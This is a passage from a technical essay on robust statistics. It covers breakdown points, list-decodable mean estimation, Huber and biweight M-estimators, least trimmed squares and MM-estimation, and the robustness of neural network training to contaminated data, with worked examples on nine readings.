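The two estimates are c apart, so at least one of them is c/2 or more from the original estimate. As c can be as large as we like, replacing five readings is enough to cause breakdown. For n readings the same argument gives a limit of ⌊(n + 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets mean rounding down. The median reaches this limit.

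The proof uses equivariance only in the equation above. *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather* (Oja, 2005) describes the idea for an even number of observations, where one can break the estimate by shifting either one half of the data up or the other half down.

*Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) generalises the proof to other groups of transformations. It uses transformations that, when repeated, move every possible estimate arbitrarily far. If Δ is the largest share of the data that such a transformation can leave unchanged, the breakdown point of an equivariant estimator is at most (1 − Δ)/2, apart from rounding in finite samples. Shifting moves every observation, so Δ = 0 for location. For scale, stretching the data about 10.0 leaves the two readings of 10.0 unchanged, so Δ = 2/9 and the limit for nine readings, after rounding up, is 4/9. The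 median absolute deviation has a lower breakdown point, 3/9. Davies and Gather construct a modified version that reaches the limit by requiring the central interval to contain more observations when there are ties.

### Breakdown without equivariance

Suppose a laboratory knows that the quantity lies between 0 and 20, so it reports the mean of its readings but replaces any mean below 0 with 0 and any mean above 20 with 20. This estimate can never be infinite, so its breakdown point is 1, the same as that of an estimator that always returns 7. Yet the single misprint of 103 still moves the estimate from 10 to 20. The proof above does not apply here because adding 1,000 to every reading does not add 1,000 to the estimate.

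Davies and Gather apply the same trick to least squares, using limits of −n and n that widen with the sample size, so that the estimator still converges to the right answer on clean data. They accept that real knowledge of the range can be a good reason to give up equivariance. In another *Discussion* of the same paper, He (2005) objects that such constructions are mathematically legitimate but violate the spirit of the concept, and he suspects that anyone who announces an estimator with a breakdown point of 1 is misusing it.

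Marc Genton and André Lucas proposed a different definition, in which an estimator breaks down when bad data can make its value independent of the good data. Davies and Gather reply that this ignores the size of the error. An insurer that had to assume a life expectancy of 75 for every man would manage, but having to assume 65 could ruin it, even though neither figure depends on any data.

The difficulty is greater for many learned models. In logistic regression, swapping the two class labels reverses the sign of the parameters, but a second swap restores them, so repeated swaps do not move the estimate further and further away. Davies and Gather show that a penalised version with k input variables typically has a breakdown point of 1 − k/n. However, if someone flips most of the labels, the fitted parameters can stay finite and still predict the wrong class most of the time. One suggestion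 is that breakdown for a classification tree could reasonably be defined as doing no better than random guessing.

Even for equivariant estimators, the breakdown point depends on how one measures contamination. For a continuous distribution, the median absolute deviation has a breakdown point of 1/4 if contamination is measured by the largest gap between the original and contaminated cumulative distribution functions. Moving the quarter of the probability just below the median and the quarter just above it to the median makes the deviation zero. This moves half of the probability, but the two functions never differ by more than 1/4. With a stricter distance that compares the probabilities of several intervals at once, the breakdown point is 1/2.

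### Breakdown and influence

A mean that trims 5% at each end has a bounded influence function. For normal data, its gross-error sensitivity is 1.83σ, so the influence function predicts a shift of at most 0.09σ when 5% of the data are bad. The actual maximum is 0.11σ. If slightly more than 5% of the data are bad and lie on one side, some bad values are not trimmed and the shift has no upper limit, a jump that cannot be predicted from the influence function.

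An estimator with a high breakdown point can also have a large error well below that point. The coordinatewise median, which takes the median of each variable separately, has a breakdown point of 1/2. But *Robust estimation via generalized quasi-gradients* (2020) notes that for d independent normal variables its maximum bias is of order ε√d, while the best possible error is of order ε. At 10% contamination, a fifth of the breakdown point, the bad observations can shift every median by 0.14σ at once. With 10,000 variables, these shifts can add up to a total distance of 14σ.

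Hampel (2005), also in a *Discussion* of the paper, says he introduced the breakdown point in his thesis to show how far one can trust the influence function. His rule of thumb is that the linear prediction is very accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable somewhat beyond half of it. The rule is rather optimistic for the worst-case shift of the median, where the prediction is 13% too low at a quarter of the breakdown point and 27% too low at half.

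### Errors short of infinity

An estimate can be useless long before it becomes infinite, and the breakdown point doesn't capture this. With four bad readings out of nine, the median has not broken down, but it may be off by 0.4, nearly six times the standard error of the clean mean.

Davies and Gather defend the use of infinity because it makes the definition simple, whereas any finite bound would have to depend on the problem. They compare the breakdown point to a derivative, which is also defined by a limit but describes what happens for small finite changes. The comparison works well for the mean and the median of a single variable, but badly for the coordinatewise median of 10,000 variables.

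Ke and Avella Medina define the threshold breakdown point as the smallest share of observations that someone must replace to move the estimate by at least η, an amount the analyst chooses. For η = 0.1, the table above gives 1/9 for the median and 2/9 for the mean of the middle seven, although the median has by far the higher ordinary breakdown point. For η = 0.2, the order reverses, with 3/9 for the median and 2/9 for the mean of the middle seven, so the choice of estimator depends on what size of error matters.

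They apply the same idea to hypothesis tests by asking how many observations someone would have to replace to reverse the decision. In their simulations, rejections of the hypothesis of zero effect were easiest to overturn when the true effect was close to zero. Broderick and colleagues' method is similar but drops data instead of replacing it. Replacement can do more harm, so a conclusion that survives dropping 1% of the data might not survive replacing 1%.

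### Bad points in the worst places

The breakdown point is also defined for the worst case, in which the bad values are wherever they do the most damage. If three of nine readings are far too high and three are far too low, the median is still one of the three good readings, although two thirds of the data are bad. Accidental errors often partly cancel in this way.

He agrees that the measure is conservative, but sees no harm in that as long as people know it. An attacker who poisons a training set may well choose the worst or nearly the worst places for the bad data. For ordinary blunders, the guarantee is stronger than necessary and may reduce efficiency. He thinks there is usually no good reason to aim for the highest possible breakdown point, and Huber considers it just as foolish to insist uncritically on nearly 50% as to use a method uncritically when its breakdown point is below 5%.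 *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* typically uses 25%.

Davies and Gather also object that the upper bound relies on bad data that are exact copies of good data, shifted by a constant. If one copy is off by 0.01, one can design an equivariant estimator that survives, but the median still fails. Rousseeuw (2005), in his *Discussion* of the paper, replies that a worst-case measure needs only one arrangement of bad data that makes the estimator fail. He adds that moving every observation by at most δ moves the median by at most δ, so the median must be almost the same with or without the 0.01 discrepancy. An estimator that survives only because of that discrepancy could fail if the data were rounded.

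### When most of the data are bad

All of these results rest on the assumption that most of the data are correct. If five of the nine readings come from an instrument that reads 2 units too high, the median is close to 12, and the four correct readings look like the outliers. Morgenthaler points out that quite different robust fits to the same data may be equally good. Davies and Gather mention a case where a minority can be recognised because a few points lie almost exactly on a straight line and the other 99% are noise. Usually, though, the data alone can't show which points are good.

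List-decodable estimation deals with this by returning several candidates, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (2020) compares this to error-correcting codes, where a decoder given a badly corrupted message may return a short list of possible originals.

Let α be the fraction of good data, which may be well below one half. In one dimension, a simple method works if all the good readings lie within some interval of known width w:

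1. Find an interval of width w that contains at least αn readings, and put its midpoint on the list.
2. Look for another such interval that does not overlap any chosen so far, and repeat until there are none left.

The intervals do not overlap and each contains at least a share α of the readings, so the list has at most 1/α entries. The interval containing the good readings must overlap one of the chosen intervals, because otherwise the search would have continued, so at least one candidate is within w of the midpoint of the interval containing the good readings. If three of the nine readings are near 10, three near 12 and three near 15, then α = 1/3 and the method returns about 10, 12 and 15.

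A shorter list would not be enough in this example, because any of the three groups could be the good one. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) makes the same point about clusters in general. It names crowdsourcing as an application, since most respondents may be careless or malicious.

With many variables, searching for such groups directly takes far too long. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (2017) describes an earlier efficient algorithm that returns a number of candidates proportional to 1/α. If the good data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, one candidate is within about σ/√α of the true mean, ignoring constants and logarithms. For α = 4%, that is about 5σ. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that the error often has to grow without limit as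 α approaches zero, whatever algorithm is used.

A longer list can reduce the error. For normal data with known unit variances and no correlations, *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) proves that some list of size

exp(O(log²(1/α)/δ²))

contains a candidate within δ of the true mean. The size does not depend on the number of variables, but it grows very quickly as δ shrinks. If the unspecified constant were 1 and 10% of the data were good, an accuracy of one standard deviation would take about 200 candidates, and half a standard deviation about 1.6 billion.

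Choosing from the list requires information from outside the data. One reading from a calibrated instrument would be enough to choose among 10, 12 and 15, but a list of a billion candidates would require much more evidence.

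## Estimators that limit the pull of outliers

When most of the data are good, one estimate is enough. The practical problem is to keep outliers from moving it without wasting the information in the good observations, which M-estimators address through the choice of loss ρ. An M-estimate of location θ solves Σψ(x_i − θ) = 0, where ψ is the gradient of ρ. One can think of ψ(r) as the pull of an observation with residual r, and of the estimate as the point where the pulls balance.

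### Four losses

- **Squared loss** is ρ(r) = r²/2, with gradient ψ(r) = r. The pull grows without limit, and the estimate is the mean.
- **Absolute loss** is ρ(r) = |r|, with gradient sign(r). Every observation pulls equally hard, and the estimate is the median.
- **Huber's loss** is r²/2 for |r| ≤ k and k|r| − k²/2 beyond, so it is quadratic in the middle and linear in the tails. Its gradient is r up to the cut-off k and stays at ±k after that.
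- **Tukey's biweight**, or bisquare, is (c²/6)[1 − (1 − r²/c²)³] for |r| ≤ c and the constant c²/6 beyond. Its gradient is r(1 − r²/c²)² inside the cut-off and zero outside, which makes it a redescending loss.

The usual cut-offs are k = 1.345 and c = 4.685 standard deviations. *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination* (Klooster and Nielsen, 2025) explains that statisticians chose both to give 95% efficiency for normal data, compared with 64% for the median. For Huber's loss, the 95% follows from the variance formula E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])². With k = 1.345, E[ψ²] is 0.710, and E[ψ′], the probability that a normal observation lies within the cut-off, is 0.821. The variance is therefore 0.710/0.821² = 1.053 times the mean's, which gives an efficiency of 1/1.053, or 95%.

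With the biweight, an observation's pull on the estimate peaks at 1.34, almost exactly Huber's maximum, when its residual is 2.1 standard deviations, then falls to zero at 4.685 standard deviations. Ignoring everything beyond that point has almost no effect on clean data, because only about three normal observations in a million lie that far out.

### Huber's estimate for the nine readings

Applying these cut-offs to real measurements requires multiplying them by an estimate of scale. The scaled median absolute deviation of the nine readings is 0.148, with or without the misprint, so Huber's cut-off is 1.345 × 0.148 = 0.199.

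Suppose the estimate is near 10.02. The readings 9.6 and 9.8 are then more than 0.199 below it and each pull with −0.199. The last reading pulls with +0.199, whether it is 10.3 or 103. The other six add up to 60.3, so the balance of pulls is

60.3 − 6θ − 0.199 − 0.199 + 0.199 = 0,

which gives θ = 10.017. The misprint changes nothing, because 10.3 was already beyond the cut-off. On the clean data the estimate differs slightly from the mean of 10.0, since Huber's loss limits the pull of the genuine 9.6. The difference is about a quarter of the mean's standard error.

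This calculation required knowing in advance which readings lay beyond the cut-off. Iteratively reweighted least squares finds out as it goes. It writes the pull as ψ(r) = w(r)r, with weight w(r) = ψ(r)/r, so the balance equation becomes that of a weighted mean. For Huber's loss the weight is 1 inside the cut-off and k/|r| outside. The steps are:

1. Start at the median.
2. Compute each reading's residual and weight.
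3. Replace the estimate with the weighted mean.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

With the misprint in place, the method proceeds as follows.

| Current estimate | Weight of 9.6 | Weight of 9.8 | Weight of 103 | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0000 | 0.498 | 0.995 | 0.002 | 10.0134 |
| 10.0134 | 0.482 | 0.933 | 0.002 | 10.0162 |
| 10.0162 | 0.478 | 0.921 | 0.002 | 10.0167 |
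| 10.0167 | 0.478 | 0.919 | 0.002 | 10.0168 |

Each weighted mean minimises a parabola that touches the total loss at the current estimate and lies on or above it everywhere else. Moving to that weighted mean therefore cannot increase the loss. Huber's loss is convex, so the iteration cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

The biweight uses the same steps with weight (1 − r²/c²)² and a cut-off of 4.685 × 0.148 = 0.69. It gives 10.022 for the clean readings and 9.984 for the misprinted ones. The estimate falls because the biweight gives the 103 a weight of zero, which amounts to deleting it, while Huber's loss still treats it as a high reading of unknown size.

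The starting point matters here. No reading lies within 0.69 of the contaminated mean, 20.3, so starting there would make every weight zero and leave the weighted mean undefined. Starting at the misprint, 103, is worse because only the misprint then has any weight, and the iteration stops at once in a local minimum. For this reason *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* starts from the median.

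### Huber's minimax theorem

Huber derived this loss by minimising the worst-case variance under the contamination model F = (1 − ε)Φ + εH, where Φ is the standard normal distribution and H is any symmetric distribution. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, describe the problem as a game in which the statistician picks ψ to minimise the variance V(ψ, F) = E[ψ²]/(E[ψ′])² and nature picks H to maximise it.

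Nature's best choice is the least favourable distribution, the one with the smallest Fisher information I(F) (the amount that an observation reveals about the centre). Its density is

f*(x) = (1 − ε)φ(x) for |x| ≤ k,
f*(x) = (1 − ε)φ(k)e^(−k(|x| − k)) for |x| > k,

where φ is the normal density. The middle is normal and the tails are exponential. One might expect the worst case to have far heavier tails, but Huber's loss caps the pull of an observation at k however far out it lies, so nature gains nothing by moving it further.

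The density must integrate to one. The middle contributes (1 − ε)(2Φ(k) − 1) and the two tails together contribute 2(1 − ε)φ(k)/k, which gives the equation linking k to ε:

2Φ(k) − 1 + 2φ(k)/k = 1/(1 − ε).

Loh's slides, *Robust Statistics*, state the theorem as a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If nature plays f*, the statistician's best reply is maximum likelihood, whose ψ is −f*′/f*. This is Huber's ψ, which equals x in the middle and ±k in the tails. If the statistician plays Huber's ψ, then ψ² never exceeds k², so contamination adds at most εk² to the numerator of V, and its contribution to E[ψ′] is never negative. The contamination in f* lies entirely beyond ±k, so it reaches both limits and makes V as large as possible. The smallest possible worst-case variance is therefore 1/I(f*).

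The table gives the solution for several values of ε. *Connections between Semiparametrics and Robustness* (2013) gives the worst case for the median as π/(2(1 − ε)²).

| Contamination ε | Best k | Worst-case variance, Huber | Worst-case variance, median | Huber's efficiency on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.945 | 1.07 | 1.60 | 99% |
| 5% | 1.399 | 1.26 | 1.74 | 96% |
| 10% | 1.140 | 1.49 | 1.94 | 92% |
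| 20% | 0.862 | 2.05 | 2.45 | 88% |

The solution approaches the mean as ε approaches zero and the median as ε approaches one. The usual k = 1.345 is optimal for ε of about 5.8%. Getting ε wrong raises the worst-case variance only slightly. At 10% contamination, k = 1.345 has a worst-case variance of 1.50, compared with the minimum of 1.49.

### Contamination on one side

By assuming symmetric contamination, the theorem leaves out bias, which does not shrink as the sample grows.

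Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001), in *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, simulated how contamination affects confidence intervals. They drew 10,000 normal samples, placed the contamination four standard deviations above the centre, and computed nominal 95% intervals from Huber's estimate with k = 1.345. The table shows how often the intervals contained the true value.

| Contamination | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
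|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92% | 92% | 88% | 82% |
| 10% | 91% | 84% | 67% | 39% |
| 20% | 82% | 45% | 8% | 0% |

More data lowers the interval's coverage, because the interval narrows around the wrong value. Jaeckel (1971), in *Robust Estimates of Location*, had earlier proved a minimax result that allows asymmetric contamination, but with a bias that tends to zero as the sample grows. Fraiman and colleagues keep the contamination fraction ε fixed and look for the shortest interval with guaranteed coverage. The optimal ψ is almost the same as Huber's, but with a smaller cut-off. For 10% contamination and 95% coverage, the best cut-off falls from 0.79 with 20 observations to 0.34 with 500. As the sample grows, bias makes up more of the error, so the best estimator moves towards the median, which has the smallest maximum bias.

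A redescending loss can remove the bias if the outliers are far enough away. Klooster and Nielsen prove that the biweight estimate converges to the true centre when the outliers are not too numerous and move ever further out as the sample grows. When the good data are normally distributed with known scale, the proof covers up to about 47% outliers. The median and Huber's estimate do not converge to the true centre under the same conditions.

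In their simulations, the biweight performs worse when the scale is unknown. In one simulation, 20% of the observations lie at least three standard deviations above the largest good one. With the true scale and 100 observations, the bias is 0.41 for Huber's estimate and 0.001 for the biweight. If the median absolute deviation is used instead, the biases rise to 0.50 and 0.20, because outliers inflate the estimate of scale, which widens the cut-off. Outliers just beyond the good data are much harder to deal with than distant ones. When the gap is only one standard deviation, the biweight has a bias of 0.52, no better than Huber's estimate, and using 6,400 observations reduces it only to 0.39.

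### One leverage point against Huber's loss

M-estimation extends to regression by replacing x_i − θ with the residual from the fitted line. This works well if only the responses contain outliers and there are many observations for each coefficient. Donoho and Montanari show what happens when there are few. With normally distributed inputs and m observations per coefficient, the best worst-case variance for Huber's estimator is

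1/(I(f*) − 1/m),

and it is infinite if I(f*) is 1/m or less. At 10% contamination it is 1.49 for very large m, 2.12 for m = 5 and 5.84 for m = 2. With m = 2 it becomes infinite at 19.2% contamination, whereas for the location problem it is finite at every ε below one. Donoho and Montanari recall that crystallographers advised keeping m above 5, and call this very good advice.

Outlying inputs are a more serious problem. Take again the nine rows with the last one misprinted as setting 90 and reading 103, which raises the least squares slope from 0.075 to 1.08. To fit a line with Huber's loss, one has to balance the pulls weighted by the settings as well as the pulls themselves:

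Σ x_i ψ(r_i) = 0.

The settings of the eight good rows add up to 36, so these rows contribute at most 36k to the sum. The bad row contributes 90ψ(r), which the good rows can offset only if its pull ψ(r) is at most 36k/90 = 0.4k. Its residual is then at most 0.4k, or 0.08 with the earlier cut-off of 0.199, so the fitted line has to pass within 0.08 of the bad point, whatever its reading. Solving the equations gives a slope of 1.08 again, and the line misses the bad point by only 0.04. The least squares line missed it by 0.49, so Huber's loss fits the bad point more closely than least squares does.

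One bad row can thus move the line arbitrarily far, so the breakdown point is 1/n, as for least squares. Morgenthaler asks whether this is a problem, since an analyst can check the data for remote inputs. In this example, looking at the settings is enough. But with 20 inputs, a row may be remote only in its combination of values, and checking each input separately would miss it.

Generalised M-estimators give less weight to rows whose inputs lie far from the rest. According to *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods*, they are fast to compute and resist a small fraction of outliers, but if ψ never decreases, their breakdown point falls towards zero as the number of inputs grows.

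### Least median and least trimmed squares

Least median of squares fits the line with the smallest median squared residual. This amounts to finding the narrowest strip, measured vertically, that covers half the points. The other half can lie anywhere, so the breakdown point is about 50%. Tukey proposed a version for location, Hampel extended it to regression in 1975, and Rousseeuw supplied theory and programs in 1984. However, the estimator's error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, and its efficiency in large samples is zero.

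Least trimmed squares, which Rousseeuw introduced at the same time, minimises the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. The breakdown point is about 50% when h is close to n/2, and 25% when h is 0.75n, which is the more common choice. The error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, where n is the sample size.

Trying every subset of h rows is possible only for small data sets. The standard algorithm uses concentration steps instead:

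1. Compute the residuals of all n rows from the current line.
2. Keep the h rows with the smallest squared residuals.
3. Fit a new line to those rows by least squares.

A concentration step cannot raise the objective. Step 2 gives the h rows with the smallest sum of squares for the current line, and step 3 gives the line with the smallest sum for those rows. If other rows now lie closer to the new line, switching to them lowers the sum further. There are finitely many subsets, so the steps must eventually stop, but possibly at a local minimum.

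The misprinted rows show how much the start matters. With h = 7, the algorithm leaves out two of the nine rows.

| Starting line | Rows left out at the end | Final slope | Objective at start | Objective at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares on all rows | Settings 1 and 8 | 1.09 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| Through settings 2 and 6 | Settings 1 and 90 | 0.061 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

If the algorithm starts from the least squares line, the bad row has the smallest residual, so the algorithm keeps it and discards two good rows. The program therefore starts from many random lines, each drawn through just enough rows to determine it. It takes two concentration steps from each, then continues with only the ten best candidates. With 30% bad rows and 10 coefficients, a random set of 10 rows has a 2.8% chance of containing no bad rows, so about 160 draws give a 99% chance of at least one clean start. With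 20 coefficients, the same chance requires about 5,800 draws.

Outliers in real data can distort least squares just as badly. For the star cluster with four giants, *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* reports that the least squares line slopes downward, although light intensity rises with temperature along the main group. The giants' residuals from this line are no larger than those of some ordinary stars. The least trimmed squares line follows the main group and lies far from the giants. *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* also applies the method to a larger data set of 56,744 stars with eight inputs, and again finds a group of giants that the classical analysis did not reveal.

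This protection makes estimates much less precise when the data are clean. For location, Klooster and Nielsen give an efficiency of about 7% when h is close to n/2, so the estimate from 100 clean observations is only about as precise as a fully efficient estimate from 7. A common remedy is to use the trimmed fit only to identify outliers, give those rows zero weight, and apply ordinary least squares to the rest. This keeps the breakdown point and recovers much of the lost efficiency.

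Klooster and Nielsen argue that low efficiency on clean data matters less when contamination is likely. In their simulations with 20% outliers one or three standard deviations beyond the largest good value, least trimmed squares had a bias of at most 0.08, whether h was given or estimated, while Huber's estimate had a bias of at least 0.41. But these simulations suit least trimmed squares unusually well, because the outliers lie beyond every good observation and the method is the maximum likelihood estimator for a model of that kind.

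### MM-estimation

Víctor Yohai proposed MM-estimation in 1987 to get a high breakdown point and high efficiency from one estimator. It uses two biweight losses, a narrow one to protect against outliers and a wide one to make the estimate more precise.

The first stage is an S-estimate. For any candidate line, define the scale s of its residuals as the solution of

(1/n) Σ ρ₁(r_i/s) = 1/2,

where ρ₁ is a biweight loss rescaled so that its maximum is 1. The S-estimate is the line with the smallest s. A cut-off of 1.548 gives a breakdown point of 50%, but an efficiency of only 29% for normal data.

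The second stage holds s fixed and minimises Σρ₂(r_i/s), where ρ₂ is the biweight with a cut-off of 4.685, also rescaled to a maximum of 1. It starts from the S-estimate and uses iteratively reweighted least squares. The result is 95% efficient for normal errors.

The second stage keeps the protection of the first because ρ₂ is never larger than ρ₁. At the S-estimate the average of ρ₂ is therefore at most 1/2, and reweighting can only lower it. Suppose bad data had carried the line arbitrarily far from the good rows. Nearly all of those rows would then have the maximum loss of 1, and since they are the majority, the average would exceed 1/2, which is a contradiction. (The exceptions are the few good rows that a tilted line can still pass near, and they slightly reduce the breakdown point.)

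The first stage is necessary in the nine-row example because the final line depends on where reweighting starts. With a biweight cut-off of 0.69, as in the location example, reweighting from the trimmed fit gives the bad row zero weight and ends with a slope of 0.075. Reweighting from the least squares line gives zero weight to every row except the bad row and the row at setting 4, and ends with a line that passes exactly through both, with a slope of 1.08. Both lines are local minima of the biweight loss, so reweighting alone does not move from one to the other.

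In the discussion printed with Morgenthaler's survey, Ricardo Maronna and Yohai advise starting from the estimate with the lowest available bias and accepting the local minimum that follows. They say it can be proved that this minimum has the same breakdown point and large-sample efficiency as the global one. They also say its bias is lower, which they demonstrated for regression and multivariate problems but could not prove in general. If they are right, choosing a good starting estimate matters more than finding the global minimum.

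### Why least squares remained the default

Morgenthaler writes that he long expected robust methods to replace least squares in statistical packages, because untrained users would find the lack of protection too damaging. This had not happened by 2007. He suspects that these users take it as fact that least squares is superior.

He also blames the number of alternatives. Someone who gives up least squares has to choose a loss, a cut-off, a scale estimate and often a starting point, and the field never settled on a standard. Seven years later, *A Parametric Framework for the Comparison of Methods of Very Robust Regression* (2014) still compared five methods as the best available: S-estimation, MM-estimation, least trimmed squares, its reweighted version and the forward search, which fits the model to larger and larger subsets of the data. Least squares needs no tuning and has a single explicit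 solution, whereas two programs using the same redescending or trimmed criterion can return different answers for the same data because they started from different random subsets.

The discussants add other reasons. Christophe Croux and Peter Filzmoser say that basic statistics courses leave out robustness and that software was missing or too complicated. The software had improved by 2008, when *High-Breakdown Robust Multivariate Methods* listed programs for least trimmed squares in R, SAS, S-PLUS and Matlab. Rousseeuw and Stefan Van Aelst cite the need for standard errors, which often rest on theory that holds only for uncontaminated data. This seems a serious obstacle for scientists who must report a confidence interval, and the simulations by Fraiman and colleagues show how badly such intervals can fail.

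Daniel Peña doubts that most people who avoid robust methods are using plain least squares. He thinks they have moved to richer models, in which outliers are only a small part of the difficulty. His example is a data set that follows four different regression lines. None of the lines accounts for more than 40% of the observations, so there is no majority for a robust method to fit. He adds that robust methods do not protect against correlated observations, which are common in industrial experiments.

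Morgenthaler agrees that more realistic models have reduced the need for robust methods. Rousseeuw and Van Aelst accept this in many cases but object that a flexible model can fit the bad data, which makes outliers harder to find. To monitor a production line, for instance, they would rather fit a simple model robustly and look for departures from it. All of these explanations are specialists' opinions, not measurements of what analysts do. Morgenthaler thinks robust statistics succeeded less visibly, by making statisticians wary of conclusions that depend more on the model than on the data.

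## Training neural networks on contaminated data

Rousseeuw and Van Aelst's objection, that a flexible model can fit the bad data, applies most strongly to neural networks. A network with more weights than training examples can often fit every example, including the wrong ones. Large residuals then no longer identify the outliers, and it isn't obvious how to define breakdown.

### What counts as breakdown

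In classical statistics, an estimator breaks down when bad data can make the estimate arbitrarily large. A network's estimate is its list of weights, but the size of the weights is a poor measure of the damage bad data does. In many networks, as with the slope θ = ab earlier, rescaling one layer's weights and undoing the change in the next layer leaves every prediction the same. Weights can also diverge on clean data. Suppose a classifier has a single weight w and two correctly labelled examples, one of each class, at x = −1 and x = 1. The logistic loss on each is log(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows, so training pushes w towards infinity while both predictions stay correct.

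Ghosh and Jana (2026) say in *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* that a regression network breaks down if its prediction at some training input, or its estimate of the error scale, can go to infinity. Because this definition uses predictions instead of weights, it ignores harmless rescaling of the weights.

Lecué and Lerasle (2017), in *Robust machine learning by median-of-means*, count how many outliers an estimator can take before it becomes less accurate than it would be on clean data, rather than how many would make its error infinite. For their estimators, this number is of the order of n, the number of observations, times the squared error on clean data. When estimating d coefficients with noise variance σ², that squared error is of order σ²d/n, so the number of outliers is of order σ²d. With σ = 1 and d = 100, that is roughly 100 outliers, whether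 n is 10,000 or a million. More clean data makes the estimate more precise, so a smaller share of outliers is enough to reduce its accuracy.

A network with a low average error can still be badly wrong at a few inputs. The threshold breakdown point of Ke and Avella Medina adapts easily to this case. For a given input and tolerance, the adapted version counts the training examples that someone would have to replace to move the prediction at that input by more than the tolerance. This number can vary greatly between inputs.

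### Can one bad response break a network?

A 2024 paper made an early attempt to extend the breakdown point to regression networks. It defines a network as broken if bad data can make the norm of its weights arbitrarily large at any stage of training. The definition excludes early stopping, because otherwise an algorithm that halts right after initialisation would count as perfectly robust. The paper claims a breakdown point of 1/n for contaminated responses whenever the loss is unbounded and its gradient does not return to zero, as with Huber's loss. If each training step averages only the h smallest of the n gradients, the claimed breakdown point rises to (n − h + 1)/n.

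The claim of 1/n is right for squared loss, because the first step moves the output weights in proportion to the error in the bad response. According to the proof for Huber's loss, the bad response adds a fixed amount to the output weights at every step, so they must eventually diverge. This reasoning leaves out the clean examples, which pull the weights in the opposite direction.

A very small network shows the gap. This is an original check, not a published correction. The paper's definition permits a network whose only trainable parameter is an output intercept θ, with every other weight frozen at zero. Training this network on the nine readings with Huber's loss is the same as solving the location problem. The misprint pulls θ up with a force of at most 0.2, however large it is, while the eight good readings can pull θ down with a force of up to 1.6. With a fixed cut-off, the breakdown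 point is therefore still 5/9, not 1/9.

A model with only a slope falls in between. In y = θx, with x taking the nine integer values from −4 to 4, each response influences the slope in proportion to |x|, and the values of |x| add up to 20. Any two bad responses account for at most 8 of the 20, so the good ones keep the slope bounded. Three bad responses can account for 11, which is more than half, so the breakdown point is 3/9. Lecué and Lerasle agree that a bounded gradient withstands gross errors in a few responses.

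A larger network can still break after one bad response, for a reason the proof does not give. Take a straight line plus one hidden unit of the common ReLU type, which turns its input z into max(0, z):

prediction = a + b · setting + w · max(0, setting − 8).

The extra unit is zero at settings 1 to 8 and equals 1 at setting 9, so only the ninth row affects w. If the typist enters its reading as 103, training with Huber's loss gives w = 92.7 and fits all nine rows almost perfectly. Least squares gives the same fit. With larger misprints, w would grow without limit, because changing it doesn't worsen the fit to any clean example.

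The predictions at settings 1 to 8 are as good as before, but the network predicts 56.6 instead of about 10.3 at setting 8.5, and 196 instead of 10.4 at setting 10. The weights and the prediction at setting 9 have both broken down, but a test at settings 1 to 8 would not reveal this.

The 2024 paper also reports a simulation with 23,328 configurations, which combine six losses with different network sizes, activation functions and data dimensions. The contamination affects 10%, 25% or 40% of the responses, of the inputs, or of single entries in the data table. On clean data, Huber's loss had a significantly lower median test error than each alternative in 37–61% of the comparisons and a significantly higher one in at most 9%. Trimming half of the squared losses worked best when the inputs were contaminated. In some settings, the squared loss had a test error more than a million times that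 of the robust methods.

Tukey's biweight did much worse than its performance in classical regression would suggest. A network starts from random weights, so its first residuals may all lie beyond the cut-off, which makes every gradient zero. In the hardest settings, some of these networks appeared to converge after one or two passes through the data without learning anything. The example of the nine readings had the same starting-point problem, but a network has no median to start from.

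The paper averages test errors only over the runs that converged, which makes a loss look better than it is when its worst runs fail to converge. The networks were also tiny by modern standards, with at most ten hidden layers of five units.

### A loss with a 50% breakdown point

Ghosh and Jana train regression networks with a loss derived from the β-divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. For normal errors, an example with residual r has weight exp(−βr²/(2σ²)), where σ is the error scale. The method estimates σ along with the network. The loss is therefore redescending for β > 0 and reduces to least squares at β = 0. The table shows the effect of β, with efficiencies for the location problem with known σ.

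| β | Weight of a residual of 3σ | Efficiency on clean normal data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 65% |

The method has a proven breakdown point of 50% for every β above 0 and up to 1, while least squares has a breakdown point of zero. In simulations with seven test functions and up to 30% bad examples, the method reportedly gave more stable predictions than existing robust methods in most scenarios.

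The guarantee is stronger than anything the 2024 paper offers, but it depends on an assumption about where the bad data are. The response at every input comes from (1 − ε)F + εK, where F is the correct distribution at that input, K is an arbitrary distribution that moves off to infinity, and ε is the same throughout. Good responses are therefore the majority at every input. The misprint at setting 9 violates this assumption because all of the data at that setting is bad, even though only a ninth of the whole data set is. The global minimum of the β-divergence loss fits the 103 exactly, as least squares does, because this doesn't worsen the fit elsewhere. Training that starts with w near zero would probably ignore the 103, since the misprint's weight would be practically zero. The protection would then come from the starting point rather than the theorem, which concerns the global minimum.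 Ghosh and Jana prove only that the training algorithm reaches a stationary point.

### Clipping gradients

Most people who train large networks already limit gradients, for a different purpose. Gradient clipping replaces a gradient g by

g · min(1, τ/‖g‖),

so that no step is longer than the threshold τ allows. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, note that the usual motive is faster convergence, and ask whether clipping also protects against bad data.

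In the location problem, the gradient of the squared loss on one observation is its residual, up to sign, so clipping it at τ gives exactly Huber's ψ with cut-off τ. In linear regression, the gradient is the residual times the input vector, so clipping caps the residual at τ/‖x‖. This also limits the influence of leverage points, which Huber's loss does not.

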